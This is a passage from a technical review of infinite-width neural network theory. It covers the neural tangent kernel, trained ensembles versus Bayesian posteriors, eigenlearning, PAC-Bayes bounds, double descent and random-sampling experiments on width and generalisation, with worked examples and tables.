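where the $\theta_j$ are the parameters. The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$.

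At finite width, $\Theta$ is random and changes during training, but both effects become negligible in a very wide network. $\Theta$ is a sum over many units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed average as the width grows. It stays close to that average during training because each weight hardly moves. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight changes by around 1% of its initial size, but these small changes add up to a substantial change in the output. The hidden representations also barely change, which limits what such a network can learn.

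For one hidden layer, the neural tangent kernel is the Gaussian process kernel $K$ plus a second term from the incoming weights. Write the factor $\sqrt2$ from the example into the network's formula, so that every weight starts with variance 1. For ReLU and two inputs of length 1 at angle $\theta$, the sum is

$$\Theta=\frac{\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

This is 2 for identical inputs, 1.603 for inputs 30° apart, 0.942 at 60° and 0.318 at 90°. At 90° it equals $K$, because the second term is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero at that angle.

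With a fixed kernel, the differential equation is linear and has an exact solution. After long training,

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network, $X$ stands for all the training inputs and $\Theta^{-1}$ is the inverse of the kernel matrix at those inputs. The trained network is its own starting function plus a correction that makes it fit the labels. Since $f_0$ averages to zero, the average over many trained networks is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$. Halverson describes this as the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks trained for infinite time. It has the same form as the Gaussian process mean, with $\Theta$ in place of $K$, so $N$ and $p$ are again absent.

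For the two training points above, the mean prediction at 30° approaches 0.393 exponentially and has reached 0.32 when $\eta t=1$. Bayesian conditioning gives 0.399.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that a wide network stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ of this linear description throughout training if the learning rate is below a threshold. In their experiments on 128 images of digits, the kernel changed during training by an amount closer to $1/N$. A residual network with 1,024 channels also followed its linear approximation closely on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a fixed width, however, the approximation error grew with dataset size.

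Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bounded the distance between the distributions of trained networks and the corresponding Gaussian process. For one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation, the squared quadratic Wasserstein distance at a given input is at most of order $\log N/N$. The bound remains useful for training times that grow as any power of $N$, but not for unlimited training. It also weakens as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix shrinks, which happens when two training inputs are nearly identical. Mosig García and colleagues suspect the bound can be improved, because the squared distance before training shrinks as $1/N^2$. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) cites this result as extending such bounds to trained networks, but only shallow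 ones.

### When a trained ensemble is a Bayesian posterior

At infinite width, the outputs of networks trained from different random seeds are still jointly Gaussian, because the formula for $f_\infty$ only adds and rescales values of $f_0$, which keeps them Gaussian. This depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the updates depend non-linearly on the outputs, so the trained networks' outputs are not Gaussian in general.

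A Gaussian ensemble need not be a Bayesian posterior. Suppose first that we train only the outgoing weights. The tangent kernel is then $K$ itself, and each trained network is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{T}K^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The part of $f_0(x)$ that is predictable from $f_0(X)$ is $k(x)^{T}K^{-1}f_0(X)$. The remainder is independent of $f_0(X)$ and has variance $v(x)$. Training replaces the predictable part with $k(x)^{T}K^{-1}y$ and leaves the remainder unchanged, so each trained network is a draw from the posterior.

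When all the layers are trained, the correction uses $\Theta$ but the starting function still has kernel $K$, so the predictable part does not cancel completely. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model, except when $\Theta$ is a multiple of $K$, which happens with the identity activation and no biases.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, removed the mismatch by adding to each network a random function with kernel $\Theta-K$ that training does not change. At initialisation, the sum is a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, so the trained networks are draws from the posterior for that prior. The table compares the methods on the two-point example.

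| Method | Mean at 30° | Variance at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian conditioning, or training only the outgoing weights | 0.399 | 0.104 |
| Gradient descent on all weights | 0.393 | 0.105 |
| Gradient descent with the added random function | 0.393 | 0.474 |

The first two rows are almost the same, but they can differ more in other networks. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the theory for gradient descent and differed noticeably from the Bayesian posterior. The variance is larger in the last row because the prior has twice the variance. Bobby He and colleagues proved that, at infinite width, their modified ensembles always make more conservative predictions than standard ones. In their experiments with finite networks, the modified ensembles could also do better on inputs unlike the training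 data.

Adding noise to training is another way to reach a Bayesian posterior. Helias and colleagues relate the posterior to Langevin training, a noisy version of gradient descent that runs until the distribution of the weights stops changing.

### Which targets a kernel can learn

Both kinds of training lead to regression with a fixed kernel, so the same theory describes how well they generalise. It uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which depend on how the inputs are distributed. An eigenfunction $\phi_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ satisfies

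$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big]=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

For strings of bits and a fully connected network, these are the products of bits described earlier. When gradient descent trains all the weights, $\Theta$ replaces $K$ in the equation.

In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) define how learnable a function is. If a target $f$ has mean square 1, and regression on its values at $m$ inputs gives the prediction $\hat f$, then the learnability of $f$ is the average of $f(x)\hat f(x)$ over all inputs. For an eigenfunction of the kernel, this is between 0, when the regression has learned nothing, and 1, when it has learned the function perfectly. They proved that without a noise term, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to $m$. Each training example therefore adds one unit to the total, and a kernel that learns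 some functions faster must learn others more slowly.

The smallest example has two equally likely inputs, A and B. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0.8 for different ones. The eigenfunctions are the constant function, with values $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0.9, and the difference function, with values $(1,-1)$ and eigenvalue 0.1. After training on A alone, the prediction at B is 0.8 times the label at A.

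If the target is constant, the prediction is $(1,0.8)$, which gives a learnability of 0.9 and a mean squared error of 0.02. If the target is the difference function, the training label is the same, so the prediction is too, but the learnability is 0.1 and the error is 1.62, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The two learnabilities add up to 1, the number of training examples.

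For larger problems, there is a good approximate formula for the average test error. Peter Sollich derived a version for Gaussian processes in 2001, and Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan brought it to wide networks in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). In Simon and colleagues' form, without a noise term in the regression, the learnability of each eigenfunction is

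$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ chosen so that}\qquad\sum_i\mathcal L_i=m.$$

The threshold $\kappa$ falls as the number of examples grows. Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above it are almost fully learned, and those well below it are hardly learned at all. If the target is $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$ and the labels contain noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$, the expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

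$$E=\frac{m}{m-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Suppose a kernel has 10 leading eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues and 910 minor ones with eigenvalues 81 times smaller. The table gives the learnability of one eigenfunction of each kind, and the error when it is the target and the labels have no noise.

| Examples | Learnability, leading | Learnability, minor | Error, leading target | Error, minor target |
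|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.363 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.539 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |

With 100 examples, the same network has almost no error on one target and does little better than predicting zero on another. On a minor target, half of the error remains after 500 examples. Widening the network further does not change these errors. A target that mixes both kinds of function has an error in between, weighted by the share of its mean square on each.

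The derivation assumes that the kernel's features are independent Gaussian variables, which is not exactly true. Simon and colleagues therefore tested the formulas' predictions against trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The predictions agreed well on artificial functions and on pairs of image classes. In one experiment, they remained accurate down to a width of 20.

The conservation law also explains why parity, the product of all $d$ bits, is hard to learn. For a fully connected network and odd $d$, parity has the smallest eigenvalue among the $2^{d-1}$ products of an odd number of bits, so its learnability is at most $m/2^{d-1}$. Reducing its error to 0.25 therefore requires at least $2^{d-2}$ examples, or 524,288 for 21 bits.

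On real data, the eigenfunctions usually have to be computed numerically from a large kernel matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found an approximate formula that avoids this. The eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variation. The eigenvalue of a polynomial that uses component $i$ to the power $\alpha_i$ is approximately

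$$\lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the data along component $i$, $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and the coefficients $c$ come from the kernel. If two components have variances 4 and 1, the quadratic functions of the first component alone, of both together and of the second alone have eigenvalues in the ratio 16:4:1. Kernel regression therefore needs the fewest examples for low-degree functions of the directions in which the data vary most.

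Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict learning curves for several image datasets, including ImageNet, from the covariance of the images and a polynomial expansion of the target. The approximation was less accurate on simpler data, such as handwritten digits and tabular data, whose components look less Gaussian. They also trained networks whose hidden features change during training, and these learned the polynomials in the predicted order, each in a time roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_\alpha}$.

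### The prior probability of the training labels

The learning-curve formula requires knowledge of the target, but a second approach uses only the training set. It is based on the probability $P(U)$ that a random, untrained network labels every training input correctly, where $U$ is the set of functions that fit the data.

For the two training inputs at right angles, the labels "yes, no" have prior probability 0.198, and "yes, yes" have 0.302. If the labels came from coin tosses, each pair would have probability 0.25.

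The probability $P(U)$ bears on generalisation because a function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Functions with error $\epsilon$ or more therefore contribute at most about $(1-\epsilon)^m$ to $P(U)$. If $P(U)$ is much larger than this, most of the functions that fit the data must have error below $\epsilon$.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* uses a precise version from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds the error of randomly chosen predictors. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, the average error $\epsilon$ of functions drawn from the posterior satisfies

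$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

A bound based on counting would replace $1/P(U)$ with the number of possible functions. A network with 785,000 parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{25{,}120{,}000}$ settings, whose natural logarithm is about 17 million. With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side would be around 1,700, so the bound would allow an error of essentially 100%. The PAC-Bayes bound depends on how much of the prior probability lies on functions that fit the data, not on the parameter count.

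Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(U)$ from the Gaussian process and compared the bound with the test error of trained networks. They used 10,000 training images and divided the ten classes into two groups of five.

| Data | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
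| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound is several times too high for MNIST, but like the test error, it is much higher for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. Both the bound and the test error also rise when some of the labels are replaced with random ones.

$P(U)$ is the product of the probabilities that the Gaussian process assigns to each label given the previous ones. Apart from a small term, the bound is 1 minus the geometric mean of these probabilities. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the geometric mean is about 0.83. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the bound is uninformative even though the trained network classifies 66% of new images correctly. The bound is better than random guessing only if $P(U)$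 is clearly larger than $2^{-m}$.

Strictly, the bound applies to functions drawn from the posterior, not to networks trained by gradient descent. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent finds functions with similar probabilities. They tested this on their seven-bit network and found that two variants of gradient descent reached individual functions with roughly the probabilities given by the Gaussian process, with some scatter. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on the same similarity to explain why the bound predicts the learning curves of trained networks.

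The bound does not change when something affects the trained network but not the prior or the data. *Position* (2025) points out that the bound, by construction, does not depend on training settings. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which researchers train a network on the correct examples plus an "attack set" chosen to make it generalise badly. The test error rises, but $P(U)$ for the correct examples stays the same. For a similar reason, a bound calculated from the infinite-width Gaussian process cannot explain any difference between a narrow network and a wide one.

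Dunbar and Aaronson's noise-like networks fail by both measures. In their limit, the outputs at different inputs are independent, so the kernel matrix is the identity. After training on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings, the posterior mean reproduces those 64 labels and predicts zero for the rest. Every eigenfunction has the same learnability, 0.5. Every set of labels for $m$ training inputs has prior probability $2^{-m}$, so the PAC-Bayes bound is no better than guessing. The model is Gaussian and so can be solved completely, but it cannot generalise because its kernel does not relate one input to another.

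## What width does to test error in experiments

As a network widens, its predictions approach an infinite-width limit, so its test error should level off. In experiments, test error usually falls before it levels off, and it often keeps falling after the network is wide enough to fit its training data exactly. A simpler function distribution could explain this, but so could predictions that vary less between random initialisations, or a bias in gradient descent that grows with width.

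### Finite networks beside their infinite-width limits

In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose with width and approached that of the corresponding Gaussian process, which was typically more accurate than the finite networks. In these experiments, test error was lower when the distribution over functions was closer to Gaussian.

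A larger study from 2020, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, found the same ordering for fully connected networks but the opposite for convolutional ones, where the finite networks had lower test error. If a simpler distribution were enough to lower test error, the infinitely wide convolutional network should have had the lowest. Helias and colleagues attribute finite networks' advantage over the corresponding Gaussian processes to feature learning.

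The evidence is also mixed for finite networks with Bayesian training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) review several comparisons in which Gaussian processes and networks trained by gradient descent generalised about equally well on data such as CIFAR-10. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences when they sampled the posterior of finite networks directly.

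The benefit of width itself is easier to reproduce. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) trained networks of different widths with a noisy form of gradient descent until they classified every training image correctly. The gap between training and test performance shrank as width increased on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper's theoretical bound on the gap also shrank, but the plots multiply it by 0.0007 to 0.0009 to match the scale of the measured gap.

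### Variation between random starts

Two networks with the same architecture and training data make different predictions if they start from different random seeds. Let $f$ be the trained output at a new input and $y$ the correct value. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[f]-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Averaging the outputs of $k$ independently trained networks leaves the first term unchanged and divides the second by $k$.

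In 2020, Mario Geiger and colleagues used this variation to explain why test error keeps falling as networks grow beyond the size needed to fit the training data exactly. The entries of a finite network's tangent kernel vary from seed to seed, with a variance proportional to $1/N$. The predictions therefore vary too, and the excess test error over the infinite-width limit shrinks at the same rate. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a given computing budget, averaging the predictions of several networks of intermediate width can work better than training one very wide network.

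The earlier example with two training inputs shows the size of the effect. The inputs are at right angles, with labels 1 and $-1$, and the new input is 30° from the first. Suppose we train only the outgoing weights and subtract each network's untrained function, so that every network starts from zero. Then only the kernel differs between seeds. Propagating the kernel's fluctuations through the regression formula gives a prediction variance of about $0.75/N$ at width $N$. The mean prediction is about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.087 at a width of 100 and 0.027 at 1,000.

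The average of ten such networks of width 100 has the same variance as one network of width 1,000. The mean prediction also shifts by an amount of order $1/N$, which an ensemble cannot remove. If we do not subtract the untrained functions, they add a variance of about 0.10 that remains even at infinite width, though an ensemble reduces it.

With Gaussian outgoing weights, the same kernel fluctuations make the untrained network non-Gaussian, as we saw earlier from the variance $V$. A wide network has both a simpler function distribution and steadier predictions because the kernel computed from its hidden units hardly varies between draws. This is the most direct connection between the 2020 claim and lower test error. The gain is limited because width does not remove the error of the average prediction, which depends on whether the kernel suits the task.

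### Double descent

As models grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size where the model first fits the training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern became known as double descent after work by Belkin and colleagues in 2019. Wilson traces it back to at least Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the target.

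That linear model is simple enough for us to calculate its test error. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the target has variance 1, and each feature is the target plus independent noise of variance 1. With more than 100 features, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. In a second task, included for comparison, the target depends on ten independent features, the labels contain noise of variance 0.25, and all further features are irrelevant. The table gives the approximate squared error on new examples, leaving out the noise in their labels.

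| Features | Noisy copies of the target | Ten useful features, the rest irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |

Both errors peak near 100 features, and the first exceeds 1 very close to that point. With about 100 features, the model can only just fit every label, and doing so requires large coefficients, which amplify noise. With more features, it can fit the labels exactly using smaller coefficients.

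After the peak, the error on the first task keeps falling because each noisy copy carries some information about the target. On the second task, the error falls to about 0.75, then climbs towards 1 (the error from always predicting zero) as irrelevant features absorb more and more of the signal. Ten features would have given a much lower error on this task than any larger number, so a second descent does not by itself make the largest model the best one.

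A network in which we train only the outgoing weights has the same structure, with the hidden units as features. When the number of hidden units is close to the number of training examples, the random kernel matrix is nearly singular and the $1/N$ law for the variance fails. Geiger and colleagues explained the peak in the test error of neural networks similarly, arguing that the size of the trained function diverges at this threshold.

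Wilson also follows the second descent in a deep residual network, ResNet-18, by widening its layers and training it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. He measures the trained network's effective dimension,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\alpha$ is a constant. It counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. It rises until the network can fit the data and then falls together with the test loss. Since the measurement comes after training, the fall could come from the prior, from gradient descent or from both.

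### Sampling networks until one fits

We can separate the effect of the prior from that of gradient descent by finding weights without gradient descent. A program draws random weights repeatedly until the network classifies every training example correctly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this guess-and-check and reports test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

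The volume hypothesis says that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. If this advantage grows with width, the prior could explain why wider networks do better.

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. If all labellings are equally likely under the prior, fitting $m$ yes-or-no labels takes $2^m$ draws on average, or about 4 billion for 32 images. According to their slides, Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network, LeNet, with more than 10,000 parameters. This network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good test accuracy. Test accuracy improved with width.

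However, the comparison grouped networks by their training loss after normalising the weights. According to the slides, SGD does much better without this grouping, because most networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found two problems with the evidence. The first was the initialisation of SGD. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between $-1$ and 1, which makes the outputs large. Once such a network classifies all the training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, and learning almost stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess-and-check and 83.6% for SGD with this initialisation. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. The change did not improve guess-and-check, because the scale of the weights does not affect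 these ReLU networks' classifications.

The second problem was how to compare networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' weight norms, but the relation between this product and the network's actual sensitivity changes with width. Peleg and Hein divided by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, measured over the training and test data. At a fixed value of the resulting loss, guess-and-check became less accurate as width increased, instead of more accurate. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

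The experiments varied the width of LeNet, from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST and from 409 to 61,326 on CIFAR-10. Similar experiments used a five-layer fully connected network and a small residual network. Each setting included 100 networks that fitted the data for each of four training sets. With SGD, test error fell as width increased on every architecture. With guess-and-check, it stayed about the same, apart from a small improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10.

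Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD rather than to the architecture. The probability that a random network fits the training labels hardly changed with width. This probability is the $P(U)$ in the PAC-Bayes bound, so the bound cannot explain why width helps.

The improvement does not seem to come from a narrow network's inability to represent good functions. When trained on 400 images, the narrowest LeNet still fitted them all and generalised well. Suitable weights therefore existed, but SGD did not find them with the smaller training sets.

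Depth had a different effect from width. Going from two layers to five lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training labels. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they limit the claim to small training sets. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) studied a small network on points arranged in spirals and found that the fitted networks with the largest volume became more accurate with depth.

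### What counts as a fit

Guess-and-check and gradient descent differ in more than the use of gradients. Guess-and-check accepts any network whose outputs have the correct signs, even if they are close to zero, whereas gradient descent with a squared loss moves the outputs towards 1 and $-1$.

The two-input example shows how much this can matter at infinite width. The table gives the proportion of networks that answer "yes" at 30°, where the nearer training input is labelled "yes".

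| Method | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Keep random networks with the correct signs | 67% |
| Keep random networks with outputs of exactly 1 and −1 | 89% |
| Train all weights by gradient descent | 89% |

All three methods start from the same Gaussian process. In this example, nearly all of the difference comes from the stricter definition of a fit rather than from gradient descent. Peleg and Hein used the cross-entropy loss, which similarly keeps pushing outputs away from zero after all the labels are correct. They also found that the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary grew strongly with width under SGD, but only slightly under guess-and-check. The bias they attribute to SGD could therefore be partly an effect of the loss function.

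Mingard and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about SGD. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network, stopped training each copy when it first classified all the training examples correctly, and identified the function it had learned by its predictions on a test set. They compared how often SGD found each function with that function's probability under the Gaussian process posterior.

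The two probabilities correlated well for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and radar data. They also agreed for several variants of SGD. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low error and low complexity. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias, while the optimiser and its settings cause smaller differences.

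For the squared loss, Mingard and colleagues conditioned the Gaussian process on numerical targets of 1 and $-1$ before converting its outputs to yes-or-no answers, much like the second row of the table. That may explain some of the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. The studies also varied different things. Mingard and colleagues chose relatively wide networks so that the Gaussian process would be accurate, and its posterior does not depend on width. So their result can explain why a wide network generalises, but not why it generalises better than a narrow one.

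### Larger training sets

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) extended random sampling to 600 training images and ten classes. They restricted every weight to $+1$ or $-1$, which leaves $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings for their basic network, far too many for guess-and-check.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics instead. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The more common a combination seems, the less likely the algorithm is to move to it. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are accurate. The longest run took 645 hours.

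The table shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image, next to the accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set. The wider network has 128 units in its hidden fully connected layer instead of 64, and about twice as many parameters.

| Data | Training images | Random, basic | Random, wider | Gradient descent, basic | Gradient descent, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
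| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 33.4% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 62.0% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

The wider random networks did better in five of the six cases, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Their average gain was 1.5 percentage points, the same as for gradient descent on the full training set, compared with 4.6 points for SGD. The random networks' gain is some evidence that width can improve the prior, although it comes from a single doubling of one layer in networks with two-valued weights. Pakman and colleagues think the disagreement with Peleg and Hein probably depends on the particular networks or datasets.

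The paper's main conclusion is that the advantage of gradient descent over random networks generally shrinks as the training set grows. For the basic network, it fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. But both methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a gap. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

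Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used molecular-dynamics methods on larger training sets. In many of their models, the most common networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this was no longer true once the network was wide enough. Width also hurts in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, where guess-and-check provably generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

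Other work measures the volume around individual trained networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found smaller volumes around networks that overfit, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many good solutions can together fill most of the total volume even if each one is small. Measuring the volume around one network therefore cannot show how most fitted networks generalise.

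### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that a model should be able to represent almost any function while preferring simple ones. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction that excludes some functions altogether. In his tests on three problems with a range of training-set sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with stronger penalties on higher-order terms did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

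He supports the argument with a relative of the PAC-Bayes bound that applies to a single trained network. If each function $h$ has prior probability $P(h)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ training examples,

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

If $P$ assigns higher probability to shorter files, a trained network $h$ that compresses to $C$ bits satisfies $\ln(1/P(h)) \le C\ln2+2\ln C$. With 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes and was trained on 50,000 examples has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Wilson cites a guarantee by Lotfi and colleagues that a network with millions of parameters has a test error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

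Wilson thinks extra parameters make a network more flexible and also strengthen its preference for simple solutions. He cites evidence that larger networks have a lower effective dimension after training and that larger language models generate simpler sequences. He suggests that the preference strengthens because flat regions of the loss, where changing the weights has little effect, take up a growing share of parameter space as networks get larger. He still considers the reason an open question.

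Most of the evidence Wilson cites concerns trained networks, so it cannot show that the preference was already in the prior. Peleg and Hein varied width directly and found little change in either the probability that a random network fits the data or the accuracy of those that do. Wilson also cites Chiang and colleagues to argue that good generalisation does not require the biases of SGD, but in their experiments guess-and-check closely matched SGD only with a poor initialisation.

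A weaker version of that argument holds up better. With 600 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues' wider randomly sampled networks typically classified 77.1% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The randomness of SGD does not seem essential either, since full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of their 18 comparisons. But full-batch gradient descent reached 89.0% accuracy in the same setting, so the randomly sampled networks made about twice as many errors.

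## Where the Gaussian picture fails: learned features and large datasets

A Gaussian process has the same kernel whatever labels it fits. In a finite network, training changes the hidden units and can make them respond to input patterns that matter for the task. This feature learning disappears in the infinite-width limit described so far. It can make a trained network differ from the Gaussian prediction even when the untrained network is almost exactly Gaussian.

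### Why the kernel ignores the labels

Take a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian outgoing weights of variance $\sigma_a^2$. For a fixed hidden layer, the outputs at the $m$ training inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance matrix

$$C_{ab}=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(w_i\cdot x_a)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x_b).$$

The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variance $V$ from earlier sections. The matrix varies between draws of the hidden layer, and its mean is the kernel $K$. Bayesian training favours the draws that make the labels $y$ more probable, so, up to a constant,

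$$\ln p(C\,|\,y)=\ln p(C)-\tfrac12\,y^TC^{-1}y-\tfrac12\ln\det C.$$

In a wide network, moving $C$ a fixed distance away from $K$ lowers $\ln p(C)$ by an amount proportional to $N$. The two terms from the labels are of order $m$. If $m$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the prior dominates and $C$ stays at $K$. Helias and colleagues describe the inside of such a network as very stiff, in that the hidden weights keep their prior distribution and only the outgoing weights learn.

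This can increase the number of examples needed. Suppose the target is a quadratic function of one direction in a 100-dimensional input space, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so all 5,049 independent quadratic functions have the same eigenvalue. By the conservation law for learnability, the kernel needs at least about 4,500 examples to reach a learnability of 0.9 on any of them, even though 100 numbers are enough to specify the direction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that networks can learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because their features adapt to the relevant direction.

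### The first correction

At finite width, $C$ has some freedom to move. Expanding the posterior to first order in $1/N$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{ab}\,|\,y]\approx K_{ab}+\frac12\sum_{c,d}\mathrm{Cov}(C_{ab},C_{cd})\,\big(u_cu_d-(K^{-1})_{cd}\big),\qquad u=K^{-1}y.$$

The covariances are of order $1/N$, and summing them over the three ways of pairing four inputs gives the fourth cumulant. The fluctuations that make an untrained network non-Gaussian therefore also let its kernel change during training. The bracket averages to zero over labels drawn from the Gaussian process, so the kernel changes only when the labels differ from what we would expect under the prior.

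In the earlier example of a ReLU network with two training inputs at right angles, the correlation between the inputs is 0.318 under the fixed kernel. The correction changes this correlation by about $-0.90/N$ if the labels are 1 and $-1$, and by about $+0.47/N$ if both labels are 1. At width $N = 100$, the correlation becomes 0.309 with different labels and 0.323 with the same label, so the hidden layer represents inputs with the same label as slightly more alike.

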